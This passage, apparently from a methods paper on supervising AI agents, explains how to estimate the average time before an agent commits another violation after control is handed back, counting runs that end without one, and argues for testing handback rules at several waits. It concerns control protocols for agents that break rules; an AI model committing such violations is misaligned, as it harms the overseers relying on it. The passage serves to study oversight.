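The last item is easy to miscalculate when some runs end without another violation. Suppose that after ten handbacks, four runs lead to another violation, after 6 minutes on average, and the other six finish after 20 minutes without one. Averaging only the first four gives 6 minutes. But the agent had control for 4 × 6 + 6 × 20 = 144 minutes and committed four violations, so if the risk is constant, the average time to a violation is 36 minutes. Leaving out the six runs without a violation would make early handback look six times as dangerous as it was.

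Testers would also have to run each rule at several settings, such as different waits or thresholds, and publish the reward and violations for each. Readers could then apply their own estimate of the harm, as in the comparison of three waits. Old records can't replace these runs, because a log from a supervisor that always waited 2 minutes contains no example of what the agent does after a 10-minute wait.
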